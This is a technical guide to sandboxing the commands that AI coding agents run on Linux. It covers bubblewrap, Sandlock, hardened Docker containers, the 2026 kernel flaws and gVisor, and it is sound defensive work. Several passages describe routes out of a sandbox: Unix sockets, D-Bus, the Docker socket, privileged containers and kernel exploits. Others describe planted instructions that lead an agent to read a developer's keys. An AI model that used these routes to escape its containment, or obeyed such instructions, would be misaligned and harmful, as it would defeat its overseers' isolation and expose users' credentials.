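Clearing environment variables is just as important, because developers often keep access tokens in them. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit these variables by default.

Bubblewrap applies file options in order, so the read-only mounts have to come after the writable workspace. `--ro-bind` stops the launch if a protected path is missing. `--ro-bind-try` skips the missing path, but the command could then create it. The developer should put an empty file or folder at each missing path before the launch and remove it afterwards. Claude Code does this, but if a session ends before the cleanup, the leftover files can stop later sessions from saving their settings.

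Bubblewrap has no options for the policy's limits on memory, processor time and process count. `systemd-run`, a tool on most Linux distributions, can run the whole command line under those limits. The cap on new files would also need a disk quota, because `--size` only limits the temporary folder.

### How Claude Code leaves one way out

The tests run without a network, but installing `tabulate` needs a connection to PyPI. Claude Code uses bubblewrap to run the command in an empty network namespace, with a Unix socket as its only connection to the outside. A network namespace doesn't block connections to a Unix socket whose file is visible inside the sandbox, so a process there can reach the program listening on it.

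In Claude Code, that program is the egress proxy. `pip` connects to a proxy at a network address, so a small relay called `socat` accepts `pip`'s connection inside the sandbox and passes the data through the socket to the egress proxy, which applies the domain rules.

Only TCP traffic can leave the sandbox, so `ping` fails, and so does HTTP/3, which runs over UDP. The sandbox also has its own `localhost`, the address a computer uses for itself. Tests can start a server inside the sandbox and connect to it, but they can't reach a database that the developer is running on the host.

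Any other Unix socket visible in the sandbox is also a possible way out. The bubblewrap documentation warns about D-Bus, the message system that Linux desktop programs use to make requests of each other, because a sandboxed program could use it to run commands outside. Claude Code can block Unix sockets for commands with a seccomp filter, but installing the filter is optional. WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, uses a Unix socket to start Windows programs, so without the filter a sandboxed Linux command may be able to start a program on the Windows host.

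Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If the sandbox then can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Users who depend on the sandbox should turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit instead.

### What Codex uses now

Accounts of Codex's Linux sandbox disagree mainly because OpenAI changed it. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a sandbox that used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. In February 2026, the developers added bubblewrap as an experimental option. According to *Commit graph*, they did so because bubblewrap treats files more uniformly, including read-only folders inside writable ones, and has finer network controls. Landlock handles such read-only folders badly, which is the cause of the `.git` problem.

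OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists bubblewrap plus seccomp as Codex's default sandbox on Linux starting with version 0.115, with Landlock as a fallback for systems where the default can't run. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* instead shows all three as stacked layers. OpenAI's documentation is the better guide, although one of Codex's commands for testing the sandbox still has `landlock` as an alias.

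Codex turns its sandbox on by default and gives commands no network access. It makes `.git` read-only, and if `.git` is a file that points to a repository elsewhere, it protects the real folder too. If the fallback can't enforce a policy that mixes access levels within a folder, Codex refuses to run the command, which is a safer default than Claude Code's.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

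Bubblewrap fixes its rules before the command starts, but some decisions depend on what the command does later. For example, an installation script might need the network at first but not once the tests begin. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a launcher of about 7,000 lines of Rust, to handle both fixed rules and rules that depend on what the command does, without administrator rights or namespaces.

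Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be decided in advance. Landlock restricts which folders the process can read and write and enforces simple port rules, while a seccomp filter blocks unwanted system calls. Seccomp pauses only the calls that need a decision at run time and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox, which can allow each call, refuse it or carry it out itself.

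The supervisor can read memory that a seccomp filter can't. But if it checked a network address there and then let the call continue, the kernel would read the address again, and another thread could have changed it in between. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself instead of resuming the original call.

Starting a new program is harder, because only the original process can make that call. Before checking the program's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter them. If the system doesn't allow Sandlock to freeze them, Sandlock blocks the program from starting.

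A developer can attach a Rust or Python function that receives these events and tightens the policy, which the kernel and the supervisor then enforce. For `invoices`, the function could withdraw network access when `pytest` starts. Wang and Zheng warn that recognising a program by name is no protection, since hostile code can rename itself.

Sandlock has several other features that bubblewrap lacks:

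- It can hold back all file changes until the command ends, then apply or discard them. The developer could review the agent's edits before any of them reached her project.
- Its network rules can name servers. It looks up their addresses once at the start, so a domain's owner can't redirect the name later. Several sites can share an address, however, and separating them in encrypted traffic requires a decrypting proxy.
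- It can connect several sandboxes in a chain. One stage might read private data without a network connection, and another might use the network but receive only what the first stage passes on.
- It limits memory and process counts through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng consider these limits good enough for buggy code, but they recommend the kernel's own resource controls against code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

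Wang and Zheng ran ten fixed tests of the restrictions, including reads and writes outside the permitted folders, connections to a server not on the list, and attempts to exceed the process and memory limits. All ten gave the expected result, which is good evidence that Sandlock applies its rules correctly in simple cases. But none of the tests attacked the supervisor, which is an obvious target because it runs outside the restrictions and handles requests from untrusted code.

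They measured the overhead on a six-core AMD workstation with 8 GB of memory:

| Measurement | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms |
| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Redis, response time that 99% of requests beat | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |
| Small network exchange through the supervisor, median | 20 µs | 55 µs |

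The differences for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, are within normal variation between runs, so Sandlock had no measurable effect there. But Redis is a favourable test because it ran under fixed rules, and a server like this, once running, rarely makes a call that the supervisor has to handle. A package installation that opens thousands of files while Sandlock holds back changes would involve the supervisor constantly, and the paper does not measure that case. The extra 35 microseconds per network exchange would hardly matter to an agent, whose calls to a model take at least a tenth of a second.

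`python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` all ran unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng leave a wider compatibility study for later. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, the company that publishes Sandlock, so independent tests would be welcome. Sandlock does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12, which rules out many computers in current use.

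### When the system blocks user namespaces

Bubblewrap fails on systems that stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 does this through AppArmor, a kernel feature that applies rules to individual programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends installing bubblewrap from Ubuntu's package repository, then loading an extra AppArmor profile that exempts it. Ubuntu 25.04 includes the profile. *Sandbox* also gives a setting that turns off the restriction entirely, but only as a last resort, because it removes the protection from the whole computer to help one tool.

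Some older systems instead solved the problem by making `bwrap` a setuid program. Debian, which once did this, calls it a security risk because bugs in bubblewrap have sometimes let an ordinary user become administrator. The setuid version also lacks `--disable-userns`. Sandlock and other tools built on Landlock don't need a user namespace, so they avoid the problem.

### Tools that break

Docker's command-line tool doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Watchman, a program that monitors files for changes, doesn't work either, so the JavaScript test runner Jest may hang until the user turns Watchman off. If switching to another version of the project means replacing a protected file, Git fails and reports that it can't remove the old one.

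If a tool only needs access to one more folder or domain, adding that to the policy is better than running the tool outside the sandbox. For the Git failure, the developer can run the command herself in another terminal.

### Nesting inside a container

Many teams run their agents in a container, where bubblewrap often can't start. The container may block bubblewrap from creating namespaces or setting up `/proc`, the folder where Linux provides information about running processes. Claude Code has a setting that reuses the container's own `/proc`, which lets sandboxed commands see information about processes outside their sandbox. Anthropic warns that this setting weakens security considerably and should be used only where the container itself provides enough isolation. If Codex can't set up `/proc`, it tries again without it.

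If that fails too, OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container, but only for repositories the user trusts. Nothing then separates a command from the rest of the container, so a malicious project could steal Codex's login from there. The alternative is to give the container enough extra permissions for bubblewrap to work, but that weakens the container's isolation from the host.

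### The kernel that remains exposed

All these restrictions depend on the host's kernel, which hostile code can still attack through system calls. A seccomp filter blocks some of these calls, but `pytest` needs many of them, and one exploitable kernel flaw may be enough to bypass the namespaces, mounts and Landlock together. Several kernel flaws from 2026 demonstrate this risk, and they matter equally for containers. `--disable-userns` helps a little by blocking access to kernel code that user namespaces would otherwise expose to the command.

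Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to withstand kernel flaws. They recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile code on machines that several customers share. The developer's tests for `invoices` are much less risky. If she knows the project and has checked the package name, the most likely problems are a mistaken command or a planted instruction that tells the agent to read her keys. The script above stops both from reaching her private files.

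## Containers: configuration and the limits of a shared kernel

The bubblewrap script runs the tests with the host's Python, so whoever writes it has to know which system folders Python needs. A container avoids that work by giving the command a complete file system of its own, while using the same namespaces and system-call filters. The container engine (the program that creates containers, most often Docker) can also cap resources and take away administrator powers. Containers still share the host's kernel, and the events of 2026 showed that this is a more serious weakness than it had seemed.

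### Images, control groups and capabilities

An image is a stored file system, usually a small Linux distribution plus the language and libraries that a program needs. It contains no kernel. The engine presents the image to the command as if it were the whole disk, and puts changes in a separate layer that it can discard afterwards. When a library gets a security fix, the container keeps the old version until the developer rebuilds the image.

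The kernel can track and cap the total memory, processor time and process slots used by a set of processes called a control group. New processes join their parent's group, so a test runner can't get around the cap by starting children. `systemd-run` also uses control groups. They stop a container from starving the rest of the machine of resources, but Docker points out that they don't protect one container's data from another.

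Linux once gave a process either all the rights of root, the administrator account, or none of them. It now divides those rights into about 40 capabilities that a process can hold separately. A web server that needs a port below 1024 can hold only the capability for that. A process in a container can therefore run as root and still be unable to load a kernel module or change the network settings.

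### What Docker restricts by default

Docker consists of a command-line tool and a daemon, a background service that creates the containers and normally runs as root. Without further options, it gives a container the following:

| Resource | Restricted by default | Left open by default |
|---|---|---|
| Host files | Everything, unless the user mounts it | Nothing |
| Image files | The stored image itself | The container's own copy, which the command can change |
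| Processes | Those of the host and of other containers | Those in the same container |
| Network | The host's own network connections | The internet, and other containers on the same Docker network |
| Administrator rights | Most capabilities | A standard set of capabilities, and an account that counts as root on the host too |
| System calls | About 44 of more than 300 | The rest |
| Memory and processor time | Nothing | Everything the host has |

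Matthieu's *Docker Security Hardening* lists 14 capabilities in Docker's default set. Docker can map the container's root to an ordinary host user, but this feature is off by default. Docker describes its system-call filter as "moderately protective", which is fair because the filter has to suit almost every program.

These defaults would already protect the developer's SSH keys and photographs, because neither is in the container. They would not stop a planted instruction from uploading the source code of `invoices`, or a faulty test from using up the host's memory. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, the kernel then starts killing processes to free memory, and it may kill any program on the host.

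### Building an image for the sample job

A short text file called a Dockerfile describes the image for `invoices`:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.14-slim
RUN pip install --only-binary :all: pytest tabulate
```

The developer builds the image with `docker --context rootless build -t invoices-tests - < Dockerfile`. Because of the lone dash, Docker receives only this file, so the installation can't read her project or her keys. The installation has open internet access, while the policy allows only two hosts, but it has nothing private to send. The packages are stored in the image, where the tests can't alter them, so the job no longer needs a scratch folder.

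The publisher of `python:3.14-slim` can move that label to a newer image at any time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) instead identifies images by digest, a checksum that always refers to the same contents.

### The hardened command

```bash
P="$HOME/work/invoices"

keep=()
for f in .git .github .claude .codex .mcp.json \
         .vscode .idea .devcontainer; do
  keep+=(--mount "type=bind,src=$P/$f,dst=/work/$f,readonly")
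done

timeout -s KILL 10m docker --context rootless run \
  --rm --name invoices-run \
  --user 0:0 --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=1g \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --security-opt seccomp=builtin \
  --memory 4g --memory-swap 4g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 256 \
  --network none \
  --mount "type=bind,src=$P,dst=/work" \
  "${keep[@]}" \
  --mount type=bind,src=/dev/null,dst=/work/.env,readonly \
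  --env HOME=/tmp --workdir /work \
  invoices-tests pytest

docker --context rootless kill invoices-run 2>/dev/null
```

| Option | Damage it limits | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| `--context rootless` | An attacker who escapes doesn't become root on the host | Network speed, `ping`, ports below 1024 |
| `--user 0:0` | On a rootless engine, runs the command as the developer (explained below) | Programs that refuse to run as root |
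| `--read-only` | The command can't tamper with programs in the container | Tools that write outside the workspace and `/tmp` |
| `--tmpfs` | Temporary files can't exceed 1 GiB, and nothing can run directly from `/tmp` | Build tools that compile a program in `/tmp` and start it there |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Root in the container loses its special powers | System package installation, packet capture, startup scripts that change file owners |
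| `no-new-privileges` | Setuid programs can't raise the command's rights | `sudo` and `su` |
| `seccomp=builtin` | Hostile code can reach less of the kernel | Bubblewrap inside the container, programs that depend on io_uring |
| `--memory`, `--memory-swap`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | A runaway test can't freeze the computer | Large test suites, and programs with many threads, since each thread counts as a process |
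| `--network none` | The command can't upload files or contact services on the host | Downloads, and tests that use a remote database |
| `--mount` for the workspace | The rest of the home folder stays out of reach | Tools that look for personal settings, such as the developer's name for Git |
| The remaining mounts | Protect the same paths as in the bubblewrap script | Changes to Git's records and to project settings |

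As with bubblewrap, the container fails to start if a protected path is missing. Docker's older `-v` option instead creates an empty folder at that path on the host, which is easy to overlook.

The daemon runs the container, so the container keeps running when `timeout` kills the `docker` command after ten minutes. The `kill` on the script's last line then stops the container and every process in it. Enforcing the policy's cap on new files still requires a disk quota.

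Some programs fail in a read-only container. protoLabs, which publishes a container setup for agents, leaves this option off by default because `npm`, the JavaScript package manager, and some command-line tools write to awkward places. Dropping every capability is also hard to keep up. The dev container that f5xc-salesdemos documents drops them all, then restores seven for things like `sudo`, `ping` and packet capture. The `invoices` tests need none of these, which is a good reason to give test runs their own container rather than reuse the one people work in.

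The script also keeps Docker's standard system-call filter. Anthropic mentions custom profiles that block more, but Docker advises against changing the default. A custom profile that allows only the calls recorded in one successful test run could easily omit a call that the next version of Python makes.

### Rootless engines and user numbers

A rootless engine runs both the daemon and the containers under an ordinary account, inside a user namespace. A flaw in the daemon therefore no longer gives an attacker control of the whole machine.

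Rootless mode also changes what `--user` means. On an ordinary engine, user 1000 in the container is user 1000 on the host, and the container's root is the host's root, so the developer should replace `0:0` with `"$(id -u):$(id -g)"` to run the command under her own account. On a rootless engine, the container's root is already her account, and user 1000 in the container would be an otherwise unused account on the host, with no right to change her project. So on a rootless engine, `--user 0:0` gives the command the rights of an ordinary user, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes even the powers that root would have inside the container.

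Some programs check only whether the user ID is 0, even if that ID maps to an unprivileged user on the host. Claude Code on Linux refuses to start as root if the user has told it to skip permission prompts, so a team that wants to run the whole agent this way in a rootless container has to sort out file ownership first.

Rootless mode protects the operating system and the computer's other users. On a personal laptop, though, most of the valuable data is in the developer's home folder, and an attacker who escaped from a rootless container running under the developer's account could read it. Running the rootless engine under a separate Linux account, with its own copy of the project, would prevent this.

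Two parts of the setup can fail without much warning. Docker notes that after the rootless engine is installed, the ordinary one keeps running with root rights until someone disables it, so the script names the rootless engine explicitly. The resource limits can also fail. Docker's *Tips* explains that a rootless engine ignores them unless the host uses the second version of control groups together with systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux distributions. If `docker info` shows `none` as the cgroup driver, the limits in the script have no effect. Even on a suitable host, ordinary users can usually limit only memory and process counts, and an administrator has to change the systemd settings before `--cpus` will work.

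The memory setting is easy to get wrong on any engine. With `--memory 4g` alone, the container may use another 4 GB of swap space on disk, if the host has it. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value prevents this.

### When the container needs a network

Some jobs need network access while they run. For these, Anthropic's example keeps `--network none` and mounts an egress proxy's Unix socket into the container. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux works the same way.

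Anthropic's sample dev container (a container that an editor such as VS Code manages, with the project mounted inside) instead uses a firewall that blocks every destination not on an allowlist. To set up its own firewall, a container needs the network administration capability. The outside proxy needs no capability, and code in the container can't reconfigure it, so it is the better choice where the extra setup is acceptable.

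### Settings that cancel the isolation

Podala Narasimha names privileged containers, shared host namespaces and host mounts as the most direct routes from a container to the host. An attacker can use any of them without exploiting a kernel flaw.

The `--privileged` option turns off the system-call filter, the AppArmor rules and the masks over sensitive kernel files. It also restores every capability and exposes the host's devices. People use it mostly to run Docker inside a container, and Docker's instructions for that require it even when the inner engine is rootless. For an agent that has to build images, a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon is much safer. Docker's free product, Docker Sandboxes, works this way.

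If the Docker socket is mounted in a container, anyone who can use it can ask the daemon to start another container with any options, including one with the host's entire disk mounted. Docker therefore says that only trusted users should control the daemon. The same risk exists outside containers. On many computers, developers belong to a group that can use the socket without a password, so an unsandboxed agent running under such an account effectively has root access. With a rootless engine, access to the socket gives only the privileges of the account that runs the engine.

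The most common shortcut is mounting the whole home folder, usually because some tool couldn't find its settings. This removes most of the protection the container was meant to provide. Mounting the folder as read-only prevents changes, but code in the container can still read any keys stored there.

Docker's `--network host` option puts a container on the host's own network, so a command inside it can reach databases and other services that accept connections only from the same machine. Docker's *Troubleshooting* suggests this option as a fix for slow networking in rootless engines, with a warning about security. Before version 29.5, a rootless engine still kept such containers in a separate network namespace, so a script that was fairly safe under an older version may expose more after an update.

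Finally, the project folder itself can bring credentials into the container. Anthropic's list of files to check before mounting a code folder includes `.env`, `.npmrc`, `.pypirc` and private keys ending in `.pem`. The script above hides only one `.env` file. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, may also automatically give a container an access token for the cluster. Podala Narasimha turns this off for containers that run generated code.

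### The kernel flaws of 2026

Engineers have said for years that containers are not a security boundary. Brooker (2023), who had said so himself, cautioned that "container" can mean several things and that the objection is mostly to one of them, isolation that relies on a shared kernel. It doesn't apply to container images, because gVisor and virtual machines can run the same images. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that in 2026 Depthfirst, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, declared that containers were "no longer" a boundary.

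Reported kernel flaws have risen steeply. For several years, each Linux release fixed about 500 known vulnerabilities. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives roughly 1,200 for Linux 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for Linux 7.2, and attributes the increase to AI bug hunters. In *Significant raise of reports*, a member of the kernel's security list writing as wtarreau (2026) recalled that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, and most were correct.

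The totals are a poor measure of danger, however, because the kernel team assigns a public vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might conceivably affect security. After the team published 432 of them in two days in July, Peter Gutmann suggested on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) that they might amount to one security problem and hundreds of corrected typing errors. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the news site Phoronix as saying that most of the flaws are low priority and many are in old or obscure drivers. A container without devices or capabilities can't reach most of that code.

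A few of the flaws were serious, and an attacker needs only one. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag both let an ordinary user become root. Copy Fail had been in the kernel for nine years when a researcher found it in April. Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws with severity scores of 8.8 and 7.8 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw limited activity in real systems that may have involved Copy Fail or Dirty Frag.

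Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, was less alarmed. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, he called the recent flaws very minor because few systems have untrusted users. That may be right for Linux as a whole, but a laptop is in effect one of those few systems if an agent on it runs strangers' code or follows instructions that a stranger planted.

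### Slow patches and cheap exploits

A flaw is most dangerous when it is public but users have not yet installed the fix. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a kernel flaw that lets code escape from a standard container. The kernel developers fixed it on 6 August. On 23 September, nearly seven weeks later, Ubuntu's two most recent long-term versions were still vulnerable, and working attack code had been public for a day. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks.

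*Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six more flaws became public in October, one with a working exploit and no merged fix. Distributions also release fixes at different times. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, Debian 13 had fixes for two November flaws by 25 November, while Ubuntu and Red Hat were still preparing theirs.

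A fix protects a machine only if its owner installs it. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a kernel flaw from 2022, according to iThome's *容器逃逸* ("container escape").

Turning a published flaw into a working escape used to take a specialist, and the scarcity of specialists protected ordinary users. In *Do containers still contain?* (2026), Rory McCune, a container security specialist, reports that an AI model produced a working escape from a newly published flaw in two hours, for $13. He now assumes that anyone who can run code in a container can break out of it. One case doesn't prove that every flaw is so easy to exploit, and McCune knows far more than most people about how to set up such a test. Still, the price is so low that even a large error in it would hardly matter. Patching has not sped up to match. A developer quoted in iTnews' *Parallel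 bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* says that AI in general has reduced the effort of finding flaws much more than the effort of fixing them.

### What hardening still achieves

Hardening stops some of these attacks outright. Exploiting one flaw that an AI system found in 2026 (severity 7.8) requires the network administration capability, so a container that drops all capabilities isn't exposed to it. A container that keeps this capability to run its own firewall may be exposed.

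The system-call filter can also reduce the risk from a kernel flaw until the kernel is patched. After Copy Fail, Docker changed its default filter to block the rarely used type of socket that the flaw depended on. Users who updated Docker had some protection even if their distribution did not yet have a new kernel. Docker blocks io_uring for a similar reason. Blocking a vulnerable feature works only when ordinary programs can do without it. The flaw that Whittaker describes is in the code for Unix sockets, which a general filter cannot block because far too many programs use them.

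Tests of complete setups have given mixed results. Red Hat (2026) tried Copy Fail in a container on its OpenShift platform and concluded that default controls probably wouldn't stop it. When Red Hat tested a related flaw called Fragnesia, it deliberately weakened several layers of protection, but the last step was still blocked by SELinux, a kernel feature that labels processes and files and restricts which may interact. Red Hat sells products that depend on SELinux, but the result is specific enough to take seriously.

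Rootless containers also did fairly well. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a laboratory test of Copy Fail against the setup that GNOME, a Linux desktop project, uses on its build servers. The kernel blocked the attempt to gain more rights. Containment was still incomplete, because flaws of this kind alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which containers on the same host may share. The tester had earlier cited Copy Fail as a reason to give every build job its own virtual machine.

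These protections don't always work together. Docker's rootless mode doesn't support AppArmor, Ubuntu's counterpart to SELinux, so Ubuntu users have to choose between rootless mode and AppArmor. For the `invoices` tests, rootless mode seems the better choice because it also limits the damage from mistakes in the engine's configuration.

The container engine must be patched as well as the kernel. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runC, the component that Docker uses to start containers. Rebuilding an image updates neither the engine nor the kernel. A new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which people tend to put off while an agent is using the machine.

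### Which jobs suit a container

Like the bubblewrap script, a hardened container protects well against mistaken commands, overeager agents and the usual attacks through planted instructions. That is enough protection for the `invoices` tests, given a well-known package and an up-to-date kernel.

A well-configured container is not enough for code that an attacker may have written to escape it. The clearest case is a service that runs programs for many customers. The same applies to an agent that downloads unfamiliar repositories and runs them overnight. Podala Narasimha calls for stronger isolation whenever agents execute generated code, though the paper offers no measurements. Exploits are now so cheap that it is hard to defend the assumption, reasonable a few years ago, that a malicious package would steal passwords and leave the kernel alone.

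Virtual machines have flaws too, including one of the two that TecAdmin describes, but researchers find far fewer of them. Where neither a virtual machine nor gVisor is practical, the developer can run the hardened container on a spare computer that holds a copy of the project and no credentials. Code that escapes from the container can then steal little, though the spare computer should also have no access to the rest of her network.

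## gVisor: answering system calls outside the host kernel

gVisor addresses the main weakness of containers, the shared kernel. It keeps the container but has the Sentry, an ordinary process on the host, answer the program's system calls. Google published gVisor's code in 2018 and is now donating the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry body that also oversees Kubernetes. Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, call gVisor the second most mature implementation of Linux, after Linux itself.

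### The Sentry

The Sentry reimplements much of Linux, including its file systems, memory management, signals and network stack (the code that turns a program's data into packets and back). Its developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language that normally stops a program from reading or writing memory beyond the data it should be using. Such errors cause many of the flaws in Linux, which is mostly written in C.

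The Sentry never simply forwards a system call. If a program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own process table. The host's kernel doesn't use that number to identify the program, and `top`, which lists running processes, doesn't show the program on the host.

Other requests need some help from the host. When one sandboxed process waits for data from another, the Sentry may call the host's kernel to put a thread to sleep and wake it later. But the Sentry constructs that call itself, so hostile code can't choose the exact arguments.

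The host treats the Sentry as an untrusted program and confines it with namespaces and a seccomp filter. Because this filter only has to suit one program, it can be much tighter than Docker's default filter, which allows more than 250 system calls. *Gvisor inside* (2018) found that an early version allowed 55, none of which could open a file or create a socket, though the list has changed since then.

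A companion process called the Gofer has slightly more access than the Sentry and manages the container's files.

### Opening a file

Suppose `pytest` opens `/work/tests/test_table.py`, which is in the developer's workspace on the host. With gVisor's current default settings, this happens:

1. `pytest` makes the same system call it would make on any Linux computer. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out.
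2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file system, where `/work` corresponds to a folder on the host.
3. The Gofer has already given the Sentry a file descriptor (a handle to something open) for that folder. The Sentry asks the host's kernel to open `tests/test_table.py` relative to it.
4. The host's kernel returns a descriptor for the file. The Sentry keeps that descriptor and gives `pytest` a number from its own table.
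5. When `pytest` reads the file, gVisor intercepts that call too. The Sentry reads from the host's file and hands over the data.

If `pytest` creates a temporary file in `/tmp`, the Sentry usually keeps it in memory instead of writing it to the host's file system. If a planted instruction makes a test look for the developer's SSH keys, the Sentry returns a "file not found" error because that path doesn't exist in the sandbox.

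In gVisor's older design, the Gofer opened every file and passed the descriptor to the Sentry. The newer method, directfs, saves that round trip, according to Edera, which sells a competing sandbox based on virtualisation. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can open host files itself only when directfs is on. With directfs on, an attacker who took over the Sentry could open files in the mounted folders directly. The keys would still be out of reach, because the Sentry runs in an empty mount namespace and the Gofer never gave it a handle to the home folder.

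Users can turn directfs off, but this slows file access. There is little reason to do so for `invoices`, since the tests may open nearly everything in the workspace anyway.

### Opening a network connection

For a network connection, the Sentry does even more of the work. If `pip` ran inside gVisor and connected to PyPI, the steps would be:

1. `pip` asks for a socket and then for a connection. gVisor intercepts both calls.
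2. The Sentry creates the socket in its own network stack. The host's kernel creates no socket for `pip`.
3. The Sentry handles TCP itself. It builds the packets, keeps them in order and resends any that go missing.
4. It writes the packets to a virtual Ethernet device, a simulated network card that links the sandbox to the host.
5. The host's kernel applies its firewall rules for the container and sends the packets on.
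6. Replies return by the same route, and the Sentry reassembles them into data for `pip`.

The host therefore only carries packets (gVisor, *Containing a Real Vulnerability*, 2020). Connections to `localhost` never leave the Sentry, so a test can start a server and connect to it without using the host's network code.

gVisor also has a host-networking mode, in which the Sentry uses the host's sockets instead. Some users choose it for speed, but it lets the Sentry create sockets on the host and brings much more of the host's network code within reach.

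As with any other container, a firewall or an egress proxy has to control whether code running in gVisor can reach a destination such as `pypi.org`, because gVisor does not filter traffic by destination.

### How gVisor intercepts a call

gVisor calls its methods of interception "platforms". gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes three, one of them now obsolete:

| Platform | How it intercepts a call | Requirement | Best use |
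|---|---|---|---|
| Systrap (default) | A seccomp filter stops the call and triggers a signal | None beyond ordinary Linux | Inside a virtual machine, or on hardware without virtualisation |
| KVM | The processor jumps to gVisor's own handler | Virtualisation support and access to `/dev/kvm` | Linux running directly on the hardware |
| ptrace | Linux's debugging interface stops the program at each call | None beyond ordinary Linux | None today, as the developers no longer support it |

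Systrap uses a seccomp filter that makes the host's kernel stop a system call and send a signal to the thread that made it, instead of allowing or refusing the call as filters usually do. The signal transfers control to gVisor, the Sentry works out the result, and the program continues as if the host's kernel had handled the call. The host's kernel has run only the code that receives calls, checks filters and delivers signals.

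gVisor's KVM platform uses KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. Pratt (2018), in *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform ?*, explained that a system call on this platform reaches gVisor's handler much as it would reach the kernel in a normal operating system. Calls from the Sentry to the host take longer, because the processor first has to leave its guest mode. The platform doesn't create a full virtual machine, since it has no guest copy of Linux and no simulated disks or other devices.

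KVM usually gives the best performance on a physical machine. A cloud server is normally a virtual machine already, so using KVM there requires nested virtualisation. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) reports that nesting noticeably slows gVisor down and that some hardware doesn't support it.

ptrace worked almost anywhere, but it switched between processes so often that programs with many system calls suffered badly. Systrap replaced it as the default in mid-2023.

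The developer should start with Systrap, which needs no setup. If her tests run too slowly and Linux is installed directly on her laptop, KVM is worth trying. The two differ in security because they depend on different parts of the host's kernel.

### What an attacker has to defeat

Under gVisor, an attacker must first exploit a flaw in the Sentry to take control of its process. To control the host, the attacker then needs a second flaw, in the parts of the host kernel that can be reached through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to exist in both.

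Go makes the first step harder, but it doesn't prevent logic errors. The developers keep any code that bypasses Go's memory checks in specially named files so that reviewers can find it, and they allow no C code in the Sentry. They also test the Sentry continuously by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

gVisor has had flaws of its own. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes one with a severity score of 7.8 in `runsc`, the program that starts gVisor sandboxes. `runsc` initially ran with root-like permissions, which let ordinary users of the host open files that should have been off limits. Versions from late March 2024 onwards don't have the flaw. It was a problem with starting the sandbox rather than a way through the Sentry, but it shows that gVisor adds some privileged code to the host as well as taking exposure away.

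People disagree about whether gVisor is as strong as a virtual machine. Perot and Chen consider the two equivalent on their record so far. Northflank's *what is gvisor* ranks gVisor below microVMs for running hostile code from several customers, because a gVisor sandbox has no dedicated guest kernel or virtual hardware. gVisor's developers reply that virtual hardware can be a weakness too, since the code that simulates a device may be more complicated than a system call. That argument is sound, but it shows only that virtualisation doesn't guarantee better security. The available evidence isn't really enough to tell whether the Sentry is as hard to break as a good hypervisor.

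### How gVisor fared in 2026

The year's Linux flaws were a good test of gVisor's main purpose. Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, offers gVisor under the name GKE Sandbox, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list which kinds of container each flaw affected. Copy Fail affected both of GKE's standard ways of running containers, but not containers in GKE Sandbox. Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and two less publicised flaws from the spring didn't affect GKE Sandbox either. Whether ordinary containers were affected depended on the flaw, the machine's operating system and the filter settings. The bulletins now advise customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary and to use GKE Sandbox instead.

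gVisor's design explains these results fairly well. A sandboxed program can request the type of socket that Copy Fail needs, but the Sentry cannot pass the request to the host kernel.

gVisor can also help where a filter can't, as with the flaw in Linux's Unix sockets that Whittaker describes. The Sentry gives programs its own Unix sockets, so they can use the feature without calling the host's version directly.

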